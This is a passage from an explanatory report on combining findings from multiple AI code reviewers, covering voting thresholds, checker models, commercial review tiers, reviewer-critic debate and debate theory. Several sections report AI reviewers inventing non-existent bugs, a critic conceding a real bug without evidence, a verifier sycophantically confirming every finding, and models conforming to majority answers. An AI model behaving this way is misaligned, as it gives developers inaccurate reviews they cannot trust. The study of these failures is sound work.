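The first subtraction removes the chance that no pass reports the finding, and the second removes the chance that exactly one does. Higher thresholds subtract more terms of the same kind. With nine passes and perfect grouping, the averages are:

| Votes needed | Easy issues kept (of 8) | Moderate (of 8) | Hard (of 4) | All real issues (of 20) | False alarms kept (of 40) | Precision |
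|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 8.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 58% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 82% |
| 5 (majority) | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.04 | 99% |

Keeping only the issues that at least two of the nine passes report removes almost two thirds of the false alarms but also loses 3.1 real issues. Nearly all of those are moderate or hard issues, which the later passes were meant to find. Going from one pass to nine added 9.1 real issues to the union, and the threshold loses a third of that gain, including almost all of the gain on hard issues. A majority vote over nine passes leaves almost no false alarms, but it keeps only 6.0 real issues, fewer than the 6.5 that a single pass finds.

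Four passes without a vote would find 12.8 real issues, slightly more than nine passes with a threshold of two, but would raise 13.8 false alarms rather than 9.0. The five extra passes and the vote would therefore remove about five false alarms but find no additional real issues.

Voting treats how often the model reports an issue as evidence that the issue is real. This works for the easy issues, which the model reports six times as often as any one false alarm. But the model reports a hard issue only a fifth as often as a false alarm, so any threshold that removes some of the false alarms removes a larger share of the hard issues. Adding passes and raising the threshold in proportion would only make voting discard the hard issues more consistently.

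The loss may be larger in practice. In Stone's log of ordinary software reviews, requiring two models to agree would have deleted more than half of the confirmed issues. However, each artifact had only two to four reviewers, which makes a threshold of two much stricter than it is with nine.

Some false alarms also survive any vote. Suppose the model misunderstands a library and has a 0.7 chance per pass of reporting each of three non-existent bugs. A majority vote among nine passes keeps 2.7 of them on average. The repeated false alarms in Mahmud's hardware experiment were of this kind. A panel of different models offers some protection, as long as the models don't share the misunderstanding.

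In the example, a threshold of three gives the highest F1, at 62% compared with 52% for the union, but the union gives the highest F2, at 65%.

Grouping errors change these figures. On average, 2.6 real issues get exactly two votes. If the grouping step failed to match the two reports for a quarter of these issues, a two-vote threshold would lose another 0.7 issues.

A team can also use the votes to sort the list instead of cutting it. In the example, about 12 findings have three or more votes, and 82% of them are real. Another 9.5 have two votes, and 28% are real. The last 18.6 have one vote, and about one in six is real. A maintainer with ten minutes can stop after the first group, while a security team can read to the end.

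Checking candidate findings can take longer than generating them. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* mentions a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, in which automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 distinct candidate vulnerabilities. Researchers then spent about 80 hours testing and reviewing them, or some 15 minutes each, and confirmed 99.

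### Sending each finding to a checker

A checker can keep an issue that only one pass reported. It only has to judge a claim it is given, which is easier than noticing the issue among everything else in the work. A checker may therefore accept an issue most of the time even if only one review pass in fifty finds it.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of real issues and 20% of false alarms. Applied to the union of nine passes, it keeps 14.0 real issues and 4.9 false alarms, for a precision of 74%. That beats a threshold of two on both counts. A weak checker, which accepts 70% of real issues and half of the false alarms, keeps 10.9 and 12.3, which is worse than the vote on both counts. To win on both, a checker here has to accept more than 80% of the real issues and less than 37% of the false alarms. It also costs about 40 judgements, one for each finding in the union, where the vote needs only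 the grouping step. (How much of a budget should go to checking is a separate question.)

The calculation assumes that the checker accepts hard issues as readily as easy ones, which is doubtful. In the Pillow runs, the model usually missed a finding because it had judged that code harmless, and a checker running the same model might well do the same. Rare findings, real or not, would then fail the check for much the same reason they lose a vote.

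A checker should do better with information that the reviewer did not have. GitHub illustrates this with a pull request that changes how a Python program caches product data, as 송 describes. Three reviewers produced three findings:

- The cache expects its expiry time in milliseconds, but the code passes seconds. All three reviewers reported this, and it was a real bug.
- Renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache. Two reviewers reported this real bug.
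- The program crashes when a product doesn't exist. One reviewer reported this, but it was a false alarm, because a file outside the change already handled missing products.

With a threshold of one, precision is 67% and recall is 100%. A threshold of two gives 100% for both, and a threshold of three cuts recall to 50%. GitHub argues that the right threshold varies between pull requests, whereas a checker that opens the other file can drop the false alarm and keep both bugs. The example favors voting because the only finding with a single vote is false. If that finding had been real, a threshold of two would still have removed it, and only the checker could have distinguished the two cases.

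Running the code is another way to get new information. Since September 2026, Copilot's review agent has been able to build the program, run its tests and execute small scripts, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). GitHub says that in its experiments this change led to more high-severity findings and fewer trivial ones.

### GitHub's three tiers

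Copilot code review offers both ways of merging, at very different prices. GitHub, which sells the service, produced all its performance figures. Help Net Security reports most of these figures, and 송 names the models in the two cheaper tiers, all from OpenAI.

| Tier | Reviewers | Merging | Median cost per review | Median time | Estimated recall | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
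| Lite | 4 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Vote | $0.19 | about 4 min | 57% | just over 1 |
| Balanced | 3 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | Checker (GPT-6 Astra) | $1.18 | about 4 min | 61% | just over 1 |
| Max | 8, across three models | Checker | $7.90 | 12 min | 67% | about 2 |

Besides accepting or rejecting findings, the checker in the two upper tiers rewrites them, settles conflicts between reviewers and combines everything into one review. The November 6 update of GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) also describes Balanced as three reviewers whose findings another model combines.

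Balanced had the highest precision of the three, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. This may be because a checker filters better than a vote, but the tiers also use different models, which could also explain the difference. Moving from Lite to Balanced adds about a dollar per review and raises estimated recall by four points, while going from Balanced to Max adds another $6.72 for six more points.

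The comparison with Max is less reliable because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including ones from outside the company, but tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. If the pull requests were comparable, Max would be leaving nearly twice as many findings as Balanced to catch about a tenth more of the issues, which would imply much lower precision. But Max may have left more findings because the internal changes were larger or contained more bugs.

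#### Replacing one reviewer with a vote

Before September 2026, Lite used a single reviewer, so its switch to several is a more direct test of voting. In GitHub's experiments on the change, developers acted on 47% more high-severity comments per review, 31% more medium-severity ones and 11% more low-severity ones. Cost per review fell by about 8%.

Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* also reports that in a production test, recall rose by 13.6% relative to the single reviewer, and the share of comments that prompted a code change, as judged by an AI model, rose by 8%.

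A vote can improve recall over a single pass, even though it removes findings, when the extra passes add more real issues than the vote removes. In the 20-issue example, one pass returns 6.5 real issues and 4.0 false alarms, while four passes with a threshold of two keep 8.0 real issues and 2.1 false alarms, because the extra passes add more easy and moderate issues than the vote removes. But the vote keeps 4.8 fewer real issues than the union of the same four passes. GitHub's test shows the gain over one reviewer, but it doesn't measure this loss because it doesn't compare the vote with a union.

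The larger gains at high severity would fit a vote that favours conspicuous bugs, but serious bugs aren't always conspicuous. For example, only a few reviewers may report a subtle security hole.

The lower cost also means GitHub changed more than the number of reviewers. If the new version already had four reviewers, each cost less than a quarter of what the old one did. The test therefore compares several cheap reviews with one expensive review at about the same total price. This is useful to a buyer, but it does not isolate the effect of adding passes.

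GitHub measures recall in production by how much additional human review a pull request still needs. This could overstate recall for any tool that developers trust, because people who believe the AI has found everything may review less carefully. It also can't count bugs that both the tool and the reviewers miss. If the recall estimates for the three tiers use the same method, they have the same problems.

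#### Two models for three dollars

GitHub also compared setups that used GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, or both, at a budget of $3 per review. The best setup with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs. The best setup with both caught 66.2%, so it missed about an eighth fewer.

The comparison holds spending equal, whereas Song's experiment held only the number of calls equal. The baseline here is the best result either model could achieve alone. GitHub attributes the gain to the models' tendency to miss different problems.

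Part of the 4.9-point gap may be luck. According to 송, GitHub notes that the mixed setups include the single-model ones, so the best mixture can't score lower than the best single model. But searching more setups also makes it more likely that one will suit the test set by chance. The test set has only 219 pull requests, and neither 송 nor Help Net Security gives a margin of error. The result also covers only recall on critical bugs, and a mixture could catch more of them while raising more false alarms.

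### How ReviewBench built its answer key

The 219 pull requests come from *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), a public benchmark introduced in October 2026. Zhou works at Microsoft and Carderera de Diego at its subsidiary GitHub, the companies behind Copilot. The pull requests cover 187 open-source repositories and 19 programming languages. The mix of languages and repository sizes follows GitHub as a whole, but the benchmark includes fewer tiny single-file changes because they give a reviewer little to find.

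GitHub built the answer key much as a team merges several reviews, in effect taking the union of the findings and then checking it. According to Help Net Security, the company gathered candidate findings from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged those that described the same issue and assessed each against a common set of criteria.

An issue that no source raised isn't in the key, so recall measured against the key is probably too high. An error in grouping candidates changes the number of issues a tool has to find. A model that contributed candidates also has an advantage, because it will tend to find the same issues again. The size of that advantage depends on how much of the key came from each model, and it matters most for Copilot, whose owner chose the sources.

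ReviewBench deals with entries missing from the key by reporting two sets of scores. The "grounded" scores count only findings that match the key. The "augmented" scores also count unmatched findings that an AI judge considers valid. Suppose a tool returns ten findings, of which five match the key, two are real issues missing from the key, and three are false alarms. Its grounded precision is 50%, and its augmented precision is 70% if the judge gets everything right.

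GitHub compares systems by grounded recall and uses the augmented scores to assess each system by itself. This is sensible because grounded recall scores every system against the same list of issues. But a reviewer with unusual strengths then gets no credit in the main comparison for finding an issue that nobody had found before. The benefit of mixing models could therefore be larger than the measured 4.9 points at $3.

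Outsiders can inspect the data and submit their own review agents, which run three times on the full set. Users of the site can change how much recall counts toward the score, which updates the ranking.

### Verifiers that vote, and specialists that can't

The team behind Claude Code combines checking and voting differently when it reviews its own software, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, which summarises an Anthropic post from October 15, 2026. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then a separate group of verifier agents votes on every finding. The system posts a finding only if enough verifiers agree, and it leaves out findings that concern only style or tidying. It lists the rest in order of severity and labels bugs that were there before the change. Each posted finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or closes the discussion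 with a reason.

Verifiers all consider the same claim before they vote on it. In a vote among reviewers, anyone who doesn't report an issue is counted as voting against it, even if they never thought about it. With verifiers, only one of many bug hunters has to find a rare issue for the whole group to vote on it.

The checker in the example accepts 90% of real issues and 20% of false alarms. If three copies decide by majority and their verdicts on each finding are independent, they keep 97% of the real issues and 10% of the false alarms. Applied to the union of nine passes, this leaves 15.2 real issues and 2.5 false alarms, a precision of 86%, and takes about 120 judgements. But the 90% could also mean that the model always accepts nine out of ten real issues and always rejects the tenth. Three copies would then return the same verdicts as one while using three times as many judgements.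 Real verifiers probably fall between these two cases, so the gain from more votes is likely to be smaller than calculated here.

Anthropic sells a version of this system as Code Review, with three levels of thoroughness. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged between June and September, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. These are the company's own figures, and they provide little evidence about the rule for merging findings, because the same team also runs automated tests, a separate security review and a staged release, and requires human approval for riskier changes. If merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth. The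 share may also have fallen because the additional changes were small and safe. TechRadar's *Good news for AI coders* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the tools can miss bugs and vulnerabilities.

Counting votes would make no sense at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, because its reviewers look for different kinds of problems. Skidmore's *大規模なAIコードレビューのオーケストレーション* describes up to seven reviewers with different specialities, including security, performance, documentation and the company's engineering rules. If only one reviewer is looking for security holes, a real hole will normally get a single vote, and a threshold of two would delete most of what the specialists find. A coordinator agent therefore removes duplicates, decides how serious each problem is and writes one comment.

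Cloudflare adopted this design after trying a simpler one, in which one model received the diff and a rough prompt. The output included vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that did not exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Skidmore reports that the new system has reviewed tens of thousands of changes and flags real bugs with surprising accuracy, but this is again a company's assessment of its own tool.

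The coordinator can wrongly dismiss the only security finding, and no other reviewer is likely to have reported the same problem. GitHub's checker and Anthropic's verifiers can make the same mistake. As the companies describe the three systems, none gives the reviewer that raised a finding a chance to defend it.

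## How an adversarial exchange changes a list of findings

If the reviewer can't reply, the checker's decision on a finding stands even when it is wrong. A reply may lead the checker to keep a real issue it would have rejected, but it may also lead the checker to keep a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer reports that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. A critic objects that the code calling the function already checks for empty lists. The reviewer can withdraw the finding, or it can look further and reply that a second caller, in the export module, has no such check. The critic then accepts or contests this reply. In some designs, a judge model or a person makes the final decision. In others, the finding is kept if the critic concedes and dropped if the reviewer does.

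An exchange like this can change the list in four ways:

| Effect | How it could happen here | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false finding disappears | Every caller does check, and the reviewer withdraws | Same | Up |
| A real finding disappears | The reviewer withdraws without looking for the second caller | Down | Down |
| A missed issue joins the list | While reading the callers, the critic notices that the export overwrites a file | Up | Up |
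| A vague finding becomes precise | The reviewer names the caller that lacks the check | Same | Same |

The last effect barely shows up in the scores, although it may save a developer an hour of searching.

These effects can also cancel out. Suppose an exchange over the earlier 10-issue report removes two of the three false alarms and one of the five real findings, then adds one real issue and one new false alarm. The list then has 7 findings, 5 of them real. Precision rises from 62.5% to 71%, and recall stays at 50% even though the exchange removed a real finding.

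### Where new issues come from

Like a checker, a critic that only judges the reviewer's findings cannot raise recall, however long the exchange goes on. To find faults missing from the list, the reviewer or the critic must search the work again.

That second search is much like another pass. In the 20-issue example, one pass finds 6.5 issues and a second independent pass adds 3.3. A critic that runs the same model and reads just as carefully would also add about 3.3. Seeing the first list might help the critic by directing it to passages the reviewer ignored, or hurt it by keeping its attention on the same few places. Only the issues it finds beyond those 3.3 can be attributed to the argument, so a fair experiment has to include a second independent pass for comparison.

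### The Adversarial Review protocol

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes an exchange for coding agents that includes a second search for bugs. A main agent writes code or a plan, then leaves it unchanged while two other agents discuss it. The reviewer reads the work and lists its faults. The critic, in a fresh session, gets the same material plus the review, decides whether each reported bug is real, and names any real bugs the reviewer missed. If the critic objects or adds a bug, the reviewer writes a new review and the critic assesses it. This continues until the critic agrees or five rounds have passed. The main agent edits the work only after the exchange ends.

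The edited version goes through a new exchange. The process ends when the reviewer finds no faults on its first reading and the critic agrees at once. Any disagreement therefore leads to another revision, even if the two end up approving the work. For repairs to whole repositories, Qiu and Gill also limit revision to two cycles for the plan and two for the code. When the task is only to review, the main agent has nothing to edit, and the output is the agreed review.

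In the first version, the critic could only agree or disagree. Qiu and Gill describe two reviews in which this went wrong. In one, the reviewer approved a pull request and the critic raised a real bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a general argument about the file, citing no code, and the critic gave in, so the final review omitted the bug. In the other, the reviewer reported one real bug and a few hedged concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative one. The final review had five comments, and the model that scored it labelled three as fabricated.

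Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, and they tried to prevent it by changing only the prompts. The critic now has to choose one of three labels:

- **Agreement.** The critic accepts the review, and the reviewer must keep every finding as it stands.
- **Disagreement with evidence.** The critic cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer must revise or drop it.
- **Disagreement as a concern.** The critic doubts a finding but has no code to cite against it. The reviewer must then find code that confirms the bug, and keep the finding, or code that refutes it, and drop the finding.

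With the third label, the critic can no longer remove a finding just by calling it speculative. Under the new prompt, the reviewer must also include any missed bug that the critic adds. This would have kept the real bug in the first case, but it also makes it easier for the critic's speculative additions to enter the list, which was part of the problem in the second. The requirement to cite code may be hard to meet when the issue is something missing, such as a forgotten feature, because there is no faulty line to point to. The constrained version had a higher F1 than the original, but that doesn't show which of these rules helped.

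An exchange can also correct a diagnosis. In matplotlib, a Python plotting library, clearing a chart wiped the settings that hide some of its axis labels. The reviewer at first accepted a fix that restored the settings afterwards. The critic objected that the fault was in the step that wiped them, and the main agent's patch then passed the hidden tests. But in a different repository, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a certain function separately. The critic didn't dismiss this as outside the task, so the main agent added code that nobody had asked for, and the patch failed.

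### Why one flaw can be enough

Requiring a citation turns a broad disagreement into a claim about particular lines of code, which is much easier to check. The theoretical case for debate takes this narrowing further, which Irving and colleagues illustrate with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime and do some addition and subtraction.

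Debate over a long proof works similarly. If Alice says the proof fails, she must name the first mistake, and she loses if that step is sound. She can't keep moving to another step, because she has already accepted every step before the one she named. Bob has to defend only that step.

The debate stays short because the debaters pursue only one line of argument. Bob needs to expose only one flaw, even if Alice has made ten other arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose points for leaving an argument unanswered. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems whose answers nobody can verify quickly. Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy, not as a prediction about real models.

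#### What the argument assumes

The judge must be able to check the final step and accept that one flaw is enough. Real judges may do neither, particularly if they cannot see the work. The debaters must also play well. Irving and colleagues had in mind agents trained by playing against each other, whereas most review systems prompt an existing model to criticise. Their game is also zero-sum, which gives each side a reason to keep looking for faults in the other's claims. A reviewer and a critic who can finish by agreeing do not have that reason.

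The honest debater may also need an enormous amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the original scheme assumed the honest side could simulate a deterministic AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. These protocols also work for AI systems that behave randomly.

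When the task is to list every issue, the debate could in principle be about whether the list is complete. If Alice presents 12 issues as the full list and there are 20, Bob can win by naming one she left out. Alice's only safe strategy is to list everything Bob could find. Irving and colleagues make the same point about choosing a holiday, where Alice has to open with the best destination or Bob will name a better one.

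But Bob's victory adds only one issue to Alice's 12, which proves that her list is incomplete but leaves the other seven unmentioned. To find those, a team would have to run the debate repeatedly or train Alice until she gave complete lists from the start. Even then, neither debater can expose an issue that both miss. Irving and colleagues recommend debaters of equal strength, so that neither can tell lies the other cannot refute, and suggest using the same model for both. The disadvantage for review is that two copies of a model have the same blind spots.

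A debate about one finding fits the theory much better. For example, whether a function crashes on an empty list has one right answer, and the two sides can narrow their disagreement to a particular function call. The theory therefore gives reason to expect debate to improve precision, provided the judge can check that call, but much less reason to expect it to improve recall.

### When debate leaves beliefs where they were

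Debate may not even improve precision. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, debate does not make agents more likely to be right on average. They study the cooperative debate introduced by Du and colleagues, in which no agent has to attack or defend a position.

In this model, an agent's belief is its probability of giving each possible answer. Reading the other agents' answers shifts this belief, and each answer counts as one more piece of evidence. For example, three identical agents might face a question with two possible answers. Each starts as if it had already seen five answers, three of them right, so it answers correctly with probability 60%. After all three answer, each adds the three new answers, including its own, to its tally. If two were right, the tally becomes five right out of eight, and the agent's probability of answering correctly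 rises to 62.5%.

| Correct answers among the three | Chance of this happening | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an average belief of exactly 60%, the same as before. Some debates bring the agents closer to the truth and others take them further away, and these changes cancel out on average. Further rounds don't change the average either. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

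A majority vote is more accurate than a single agent. A vote on three agents' first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and with nine agents this rises to 73%. If the three agents debate for one round before voting, accuracy falls slightly, to 64.2%. After the debate, the agents tend to be right or wrong together because they have all seen the same answers.

Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of real agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. An exception was simple arithmetic with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. One agent alone was right 81% of the time, but a vote among five agents after three rounds of debate was right only 67% of the time. Debate seems to have pushed those agents away from correct answers.

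#### What lets debate help

In this theoretical model, debate leaves an agent's belief unchanged on average only if that belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from. This holds if all the agents are identical and can see all the answers. If they differ, a weak agent can learn from stronger ones, but the strong agents also move towards the weak one. Their collective belief still stays the same on average if they all see each other's answers and hold their beliefs equally firmly. Mixing different language models is therefore not enough to make debate useful in this theoretical model, although it may improve the agents' initial answers.

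The more doubtful assumption for review is that an answer gets the same weight whatever argument comes with it. Suppose instead that correct answers come with better arguments, so agents give each one double weight. In the example, the average belief after one round rises from 60% to 66.3%. If wrong answers are more persuasive and get the double weight, it falls to 53.5%. Citing code could therefore help, because it is usually easier to find a line that supports a true claim than one that supports a false claim.

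Several later papers give debate an advantage of this kind. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents also take account of each other's confidence, and the average belief in the right answer rises if confidence correlates with being right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise what they read, which has the same effect if their criticism favours the truth. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which an agent could never change its answer once it was right. After five rounds on a set of formal logic questions, accuracy was 68.3% instead of 50.0%, but this method requires knowing the right answer in advance. They also tried more realistic versions that nudge agents towards the majority's answer. These did better than ordinary debate, but on average scored below a plain vote without debate.

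Other theorists start from different assumptions and get a more favourable result. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reports a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote if the agents use it to infer the concepts behind a question. Experimental results also vary by model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports little gain over voting for Qwen2.5-3B, as the martingale would predict, but a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B under the same protocol. The neutral result is therefore best treated as a baseline that a particular debate has to beat.

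For review, this result is a reason not to let models simply exchange verdicts on a finding, but it is not an argument for voting instead. The proof that voting helps assumes that the right answer is the one agents are most likely to give, which isn't true of the hard issues in the 20-issue example. The theoretical model also has a fixed set of possible answers, so it doesn't cover a critic raising an issue that nobody had considered. Choi and colleagues tested one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and found little change from round to round. But they scored the summaries by how much wording they shared with a reference text, which is a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer would find.

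### Agreement without persuasion

Agents sometimes change their answers because other agents disagree, not because of a good argument. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of their biased positions during debate. In a review, an agent that changes its answer this way can remove a real issue or keep a false alarm, and the final list will look as if two models had independently agreed on it.

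A model that gives in may still retain the reasoning behind its first answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), models completed statements that depended on an intermediate fact, then saw other agents unanimously give a different answer. Even when a model switched to the majority's answer, its activations still contained the fact behind its original one. Qwen3.5-4B switched 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when the experimenters hid it. If this carries over to review, a reviewer that has to defend a finding in a new session should at least see the finding's original wording and evidence.

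*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models conform more to a wrong answer when it comes from agents presented as members of their own group, and less when it comes from outsiders. In Adversarial Review, Qiu and Gill tell the critic that it is assessing a fellow engineer's review. This might make the critic more lenient, although they do not test a different wording.

With only a reviewer and a critic, neither model faces a majority, but their exchange ends when they agree, so conceding is the quickest way to finish. Letting them report an unresolved disagreement to a person or a judge can reduce this pressure. The reader then has a few more findings to check, but a real issue is no longer dropped just because one model conceded.

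### Song's second round

Song reported two experiments in which further stages of review seemed to do more harm than good, or to have no effect. Both appear in single-author preprints that have not been peer reviewed, and in the later paper on second models Song declines to rely on their conclusions.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 Korean artifacts as that later paper, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed an artifact and wrote follow-up questions. A separate session, playing the author, saw the artifact and answered them. A new reviewer session then read the artifact, the questions and the answers, and reported additional findings. Song compared this with a single pass, with a second round that included only the questions, and with a second pass that saw nothing from the first. The table gives averages per artifact.

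| Review | Planted errors found (of 5) | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.64 | 5.23 | 52.9% |
| Second round, questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 59.1% |
| Second round, questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 60.7% |
| Second fresh pass, findings pooled | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62.0% |

The exchange raised false positives by 62% and reduced F1 from 37.6% to 30.3%. Recall rose, although the later paper describes the result as more false positives "without improving recall".

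Song attributes the increase in false positives to "false positive pressure", where asking a reviewer for more errors after it has found the easy ones makes it invent some. But the fresh second pass ran without the first pass's findings and still produced more false positives than the exchange. Pooling two lists can account for most of the increase. The exchange's totals equal the first round's findings plus the new ones from the second. Nothing in this design removed a finding, so the number of false positives could not fall, and the experiment doesn't test whether a critic can filter a list.

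Song's results do show that a second look may add little. The second round with questions and answers found 0.37 new planted errors per artifact and 3.24 new false positives, or almost nine false positives for each error. The fresh pass produced about ten for each error, compared with two in the first pass. Some of these false positives may be real faults that nobody planted. Song also counts repeated reports of the same error against precision, which greatly lowers the fresh pass's precision because it finds many of the same errors again. Merging the duplicates would narrow the gap.

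The exchange also caused a problem in a pilot, where the reviewer sometimes criticised the author's answers instead of the artifact. In one case, three of its four new findings were about the answers. Telling the reviewer to use the answers only for reference reduced false positives in the pilot from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact. A critic could make the same mistake by attacking a badly worded finding without checking whether the bug it describes is real.

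Song recommends parallel passes instead. A vote that kept findings reported by at least two of three independent passes had an F1 of 39.3%, the highest in the experiment. It needed three model calls, plus matching the findings, while the exchange needed four. The improvement over a single pass is small, though, and F1 does not show how many real issues the vote discarded.

The revised version of *Cross-Context Review* (2026), another of Song's preprints on the same artifacts, reports that a second review in a fresh session clearly outperforms one in the same conversation as the first. The broader advantages that the original version claimed for fresh sessions are not significant across runs.

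### A pipeline that accepted everything

In the other experiment, the added stages did not filter out any findings. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot on only three artifacts, with Claude Opus 4.6 as worker, verifier and director. The worker reported 15 findings. The verifier, which could confirm or reject each one, confirmed all 15, and the director, which made the final decision, accepted them all. F1 stayed at 32.9%.

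The three artifacts contained 15 planted errors, so that score implies only about five findings matched one. The verifier also accepted the other ten or so, giving detailed and confident reasons. Song calls this sycophancy and attributes it to the verifier seeing the worker's conclusions. That may be right, but a model may also agree with a finding because it makes the same misjudgement each time it reads the passage. To separate the two explanations, Song would have needed a verifier that judged the same passages without seeing the worker's reasoning.

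The worker could not reply, so this was a chain of checkers rather than a debate. A reply would have changed nothing, because there were no objections to answer. A team can test whether its own verifier or critic accepts findings too easily by adding a few that the team knows are false. If the model accepts those too, its approval of the rest is very weak evidence that they are correct.

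## Debate against sampling at equal cost, on questions with one right answer

A debate between models uses more compute than the same number of independent passes, because every turn after the opening round includes reading what the others have written. To test whether debate is worth the extra compute, an experiment has to give the independent passes the same total compute. Researchers have run most such experiments on questions with one right answer, where a majority vote can combine many independent answers into one.

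### What a debate costs

Suppose n agents debate for t rounds about an artifact of A tokens, and each message is r tokens long. Everyone reads the artifact in every round, which comes to ntA tokens. If everyone also reads all earlier messages, each agent takes in another nr tokens in the second round, 2nr in the third, and so on. Over all agents and rounds:

tokens read in a debate = ntA + n²r × t(t − 1)/2

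tokens read in nt independent passes = ntA

With three agents, three rounds and 2,000-token messages, debate adds 54,000 tokens of reading, however long the artifact is. For a 2,000-token artifact, debate requires reading 72,000 tokens in total, four times the 18,000 required for nine independent passes. For a 20,000-token artifact, it requires 234,000 tokens, only 1.3 times the 180,000 required for the independent passes.

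The difference in price is usually smaller, because both methods write nine messages and providers generally charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Prompt caching also reduces the difference. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when another call begins with the same text. The table gives the cost of the debate divided by the cost of nine passes, assuming that a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads, and that caching cuts the price of a token it reads to a tenth.

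| Debate relative to nine passes | 2,000-token artifact | 20,000-token artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Tokens read and written | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Price without caching | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Price with caching | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Caching only works on the text before the first difference between two prompts. If each agent's prompt opens with a different line, such as "You are agent 2", caching saves nothing on the text after that line.

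This debate uses enough tokens for 22 independent passes over the short artifact, or 11 over the long one. Debates in which agents read only the others' latest messages use fewer tokens. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) derives the equivalent number of passes for that design. In the notation used here, it is nt + (t − 1)n(n − 1) × r/(A + r), which gives 15 passes for the short artifact and 10 for the long one.

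Debate can take longer than independent passes even when the two cost the same. Nine passes can run at the same time, so a team waits about as long as the slowest pass takes. Three rounds of debate have to run in sequence, and no round can start until every agent has finished the previous one. The growing transcript also has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

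#### One model that reasons for longer

The same compute could also go to a single, longer pass, in which one model reads the artifact only once and reasons at length. This is slower than parallel passes because the model has to write its reasoning in sequence.

Tran and Kiela compared a single model with groups of agents, giving the single model as many reasoning tokens as the whole group. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who re-read their tables, the groups scored 0.7 percentage points lower on average over 96 comparisons. But in 48 of those comparisons, the "group" was one model refining its own work step by step. Without them, the groups were 0.2 points ahead, which is effectively a tie.

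The size of the budget seems to matter more. In the published results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected, groups of models did 7.7 points better than a single model when the reasoning was 100 tokens long, and 1.2 to 3.5 points worse at 500 tokens or more. A team that wants to spend more on review should probably give its model enough tokens to finish reasoning before adding a second model.

### Reading an unequal comparison

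When experimenters say they matched the budget, they may mean the number of calls, the tokens generated, all tokens, or dollars. Two methods matched on one of these measures can differ severalfold on another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes counting a win for debate only if the independent samples had at least as much of the resource in question, but counting a tie or a loss even if they had less, since more compute could only have helped the samples.

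Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if every agent reads the same input, no exchange can add information about the answer that the input didn't already contain. But real models don't extract everything from what they read, so only experiments can show whether debate or repeated sampling makes better use of extra computation on the same text.

### Three rounds of debate or nine votes

The largest of these experiments is in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. It compared two ways of using nine generated answers. In the debate, three copies of a model answered, read each other's answers and revised their own twice, and a majority vote decided the result. In the control, the same model answered nine times independently, again with a majority vote. Each task had 100 problems. MMLU covers academic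 subjects, and CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy of the 23 models.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
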